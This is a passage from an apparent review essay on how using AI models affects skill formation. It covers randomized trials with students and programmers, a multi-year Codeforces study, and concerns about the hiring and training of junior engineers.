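|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | A Python library | Same day | 50% | 67% |
| New South Wales | Introductory C | Two days later | 39% | 52% |
| *Supporting or Replacing* | Mathematical proofs | Midterm exam | 70 points | 72 points |
| Contractor and Reyes | A technical subject | One week later | 54% | 50% |

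In both trials, people with AI worked for about as long as people without it, so time spent doesn't explain the difference between the top and bottom rows.

What they did in that time probably explains more of it. In the last trial, 61% of the students who used ChatGPT mainly had it explain things, only 9% mainly had it do the work, and most of the others did both. Half of the programmers in the table of six habits had relied on the assistant to write or fix their code. The few students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in better essays, but a week later, without it, they no longer had any advantage.

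The work that people handed over also differed. A student who lets a model draft a paragraph about gene editing has more time to read about gene editing, the subject the test covered, while a programmer who lets a model fix an error in her Trio code skips the debugging that the quiz tested.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a larger set of trials and finds that results tend to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. The best evidence is a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, because the researchers assigned the type of help at random. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but then 17% worse on an exam taken without it. Other students used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They did even better in practice, and their exam results were not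 detectably worse than those of students without AI.

Fan is cautious about drawing conclusions because the researchers controlled what the chatbot offered but not how the students thought, and a student can read hints as passively as answers. Most of the other evidence depends on habits that people chose for themselves.

### Practice over several years

These trials lasted from an hour to a few months. Yao studied a much longer period, using the practice and contest results of 10,419 people on the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't tell from the site who used AI, so he looked for possible signs of it. A person who pastes in a model's solution should solve more problems on the first attempt and make fewer quick corrections.

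After the release of ChatGPT, people improved less in contests if their practice showed these traces more strongly. A typical difference between users (one standard deviation) went with a shortfall of about 18 rating points, or 6% of the average gain. The link was weaker, and could be due to chance, among those who had competed in the two elite contests where AI is banned and competitors are monitored. Among recent entrants who reached the university contest, a stronger shift toward AI-like practice went with somewhat better team results.

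Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds of elite contests filter out people who let AI replace their practice, and that those who remain use it to practise better. The explanation fits the trials, but it rests on a guess about who was using AI. Good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, and the change in people's habits did not closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The 6% is also small. If AI had stopped most of these people from learning, the record should look much worse.

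This work gives some support to the argument's claim about skill. People tend to learn less from a task when they let a model do the part that would have taught them something. Engineers can avoid this loss by using the model differently, though under a deadline they may not.

### Junior engineers

Senior engineers learned to program before agents existed, so they can draw on that knowledge when they delegate. Bainbridge described the same situation in automatic plants in 1983. The first operators had run the plants by hand, and people worried that the industry was "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

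Fan cites two studies that found firms hiring fewer juniors after adopting AI, and Choudhuri and colleagues cite another that found start-ups built around AI had teams about 25% smaller than comparable start-ups. This doesn't establish that agents took the juniors' jobs, since firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in other ways. But it is plausible, because agents are good at the simple forms, scripts and small clean-ups that used to be a junior's first tasks.

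The larger fear is that too few people will become senior engineers in ten or fifteen years. Nobody can have observed this yet, because agents have been able to do most of a junior's work for only a year or two. The closest precedent Yao mentions is robotic surgery. Once an expert could control the whole operation from a console, trainees had less to do and could no longer learn surgery the usual way, by taking part. Some found other ways to learn.

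Results may vary widely among junior engineers. Yao also describes a three-month trial with patent lawyers, in which senior lawyers who had used an AI drafting tool later did better without it than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them than usual did either very well or very badly. It seems that some of them learned from the tool and others relied on it to do the work.

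The Brazilian newcomers think employers increasingly want people who can judge what an AI produces, but that learning with AI makes this judgment harder to acquire. Their rule is to use AI only where they can check it. This is a sensible protection, but it leaves them without help where they know least, unless they ask for explanations. There were only 13 of them, mostly contacts of the researchers, and they were describing their own habits.

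Training has started to change in some places. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) criticizes engineering courses for teaching people to produce things but barely teaching them to supervise automation. Adrian Harwood, who runs research software engineering at the University of Manchester, told Stokel-Walker that banning the tools would be futile. In his department, no junior does a project alone. Seniors review juniors' changes, including AI-written code, and point out problems the juniors don't yet have the experience to see.

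Employers and teachers can also test people without AI from time to time, as the elite contests do, but they would have to supervise the tests. In an early pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.
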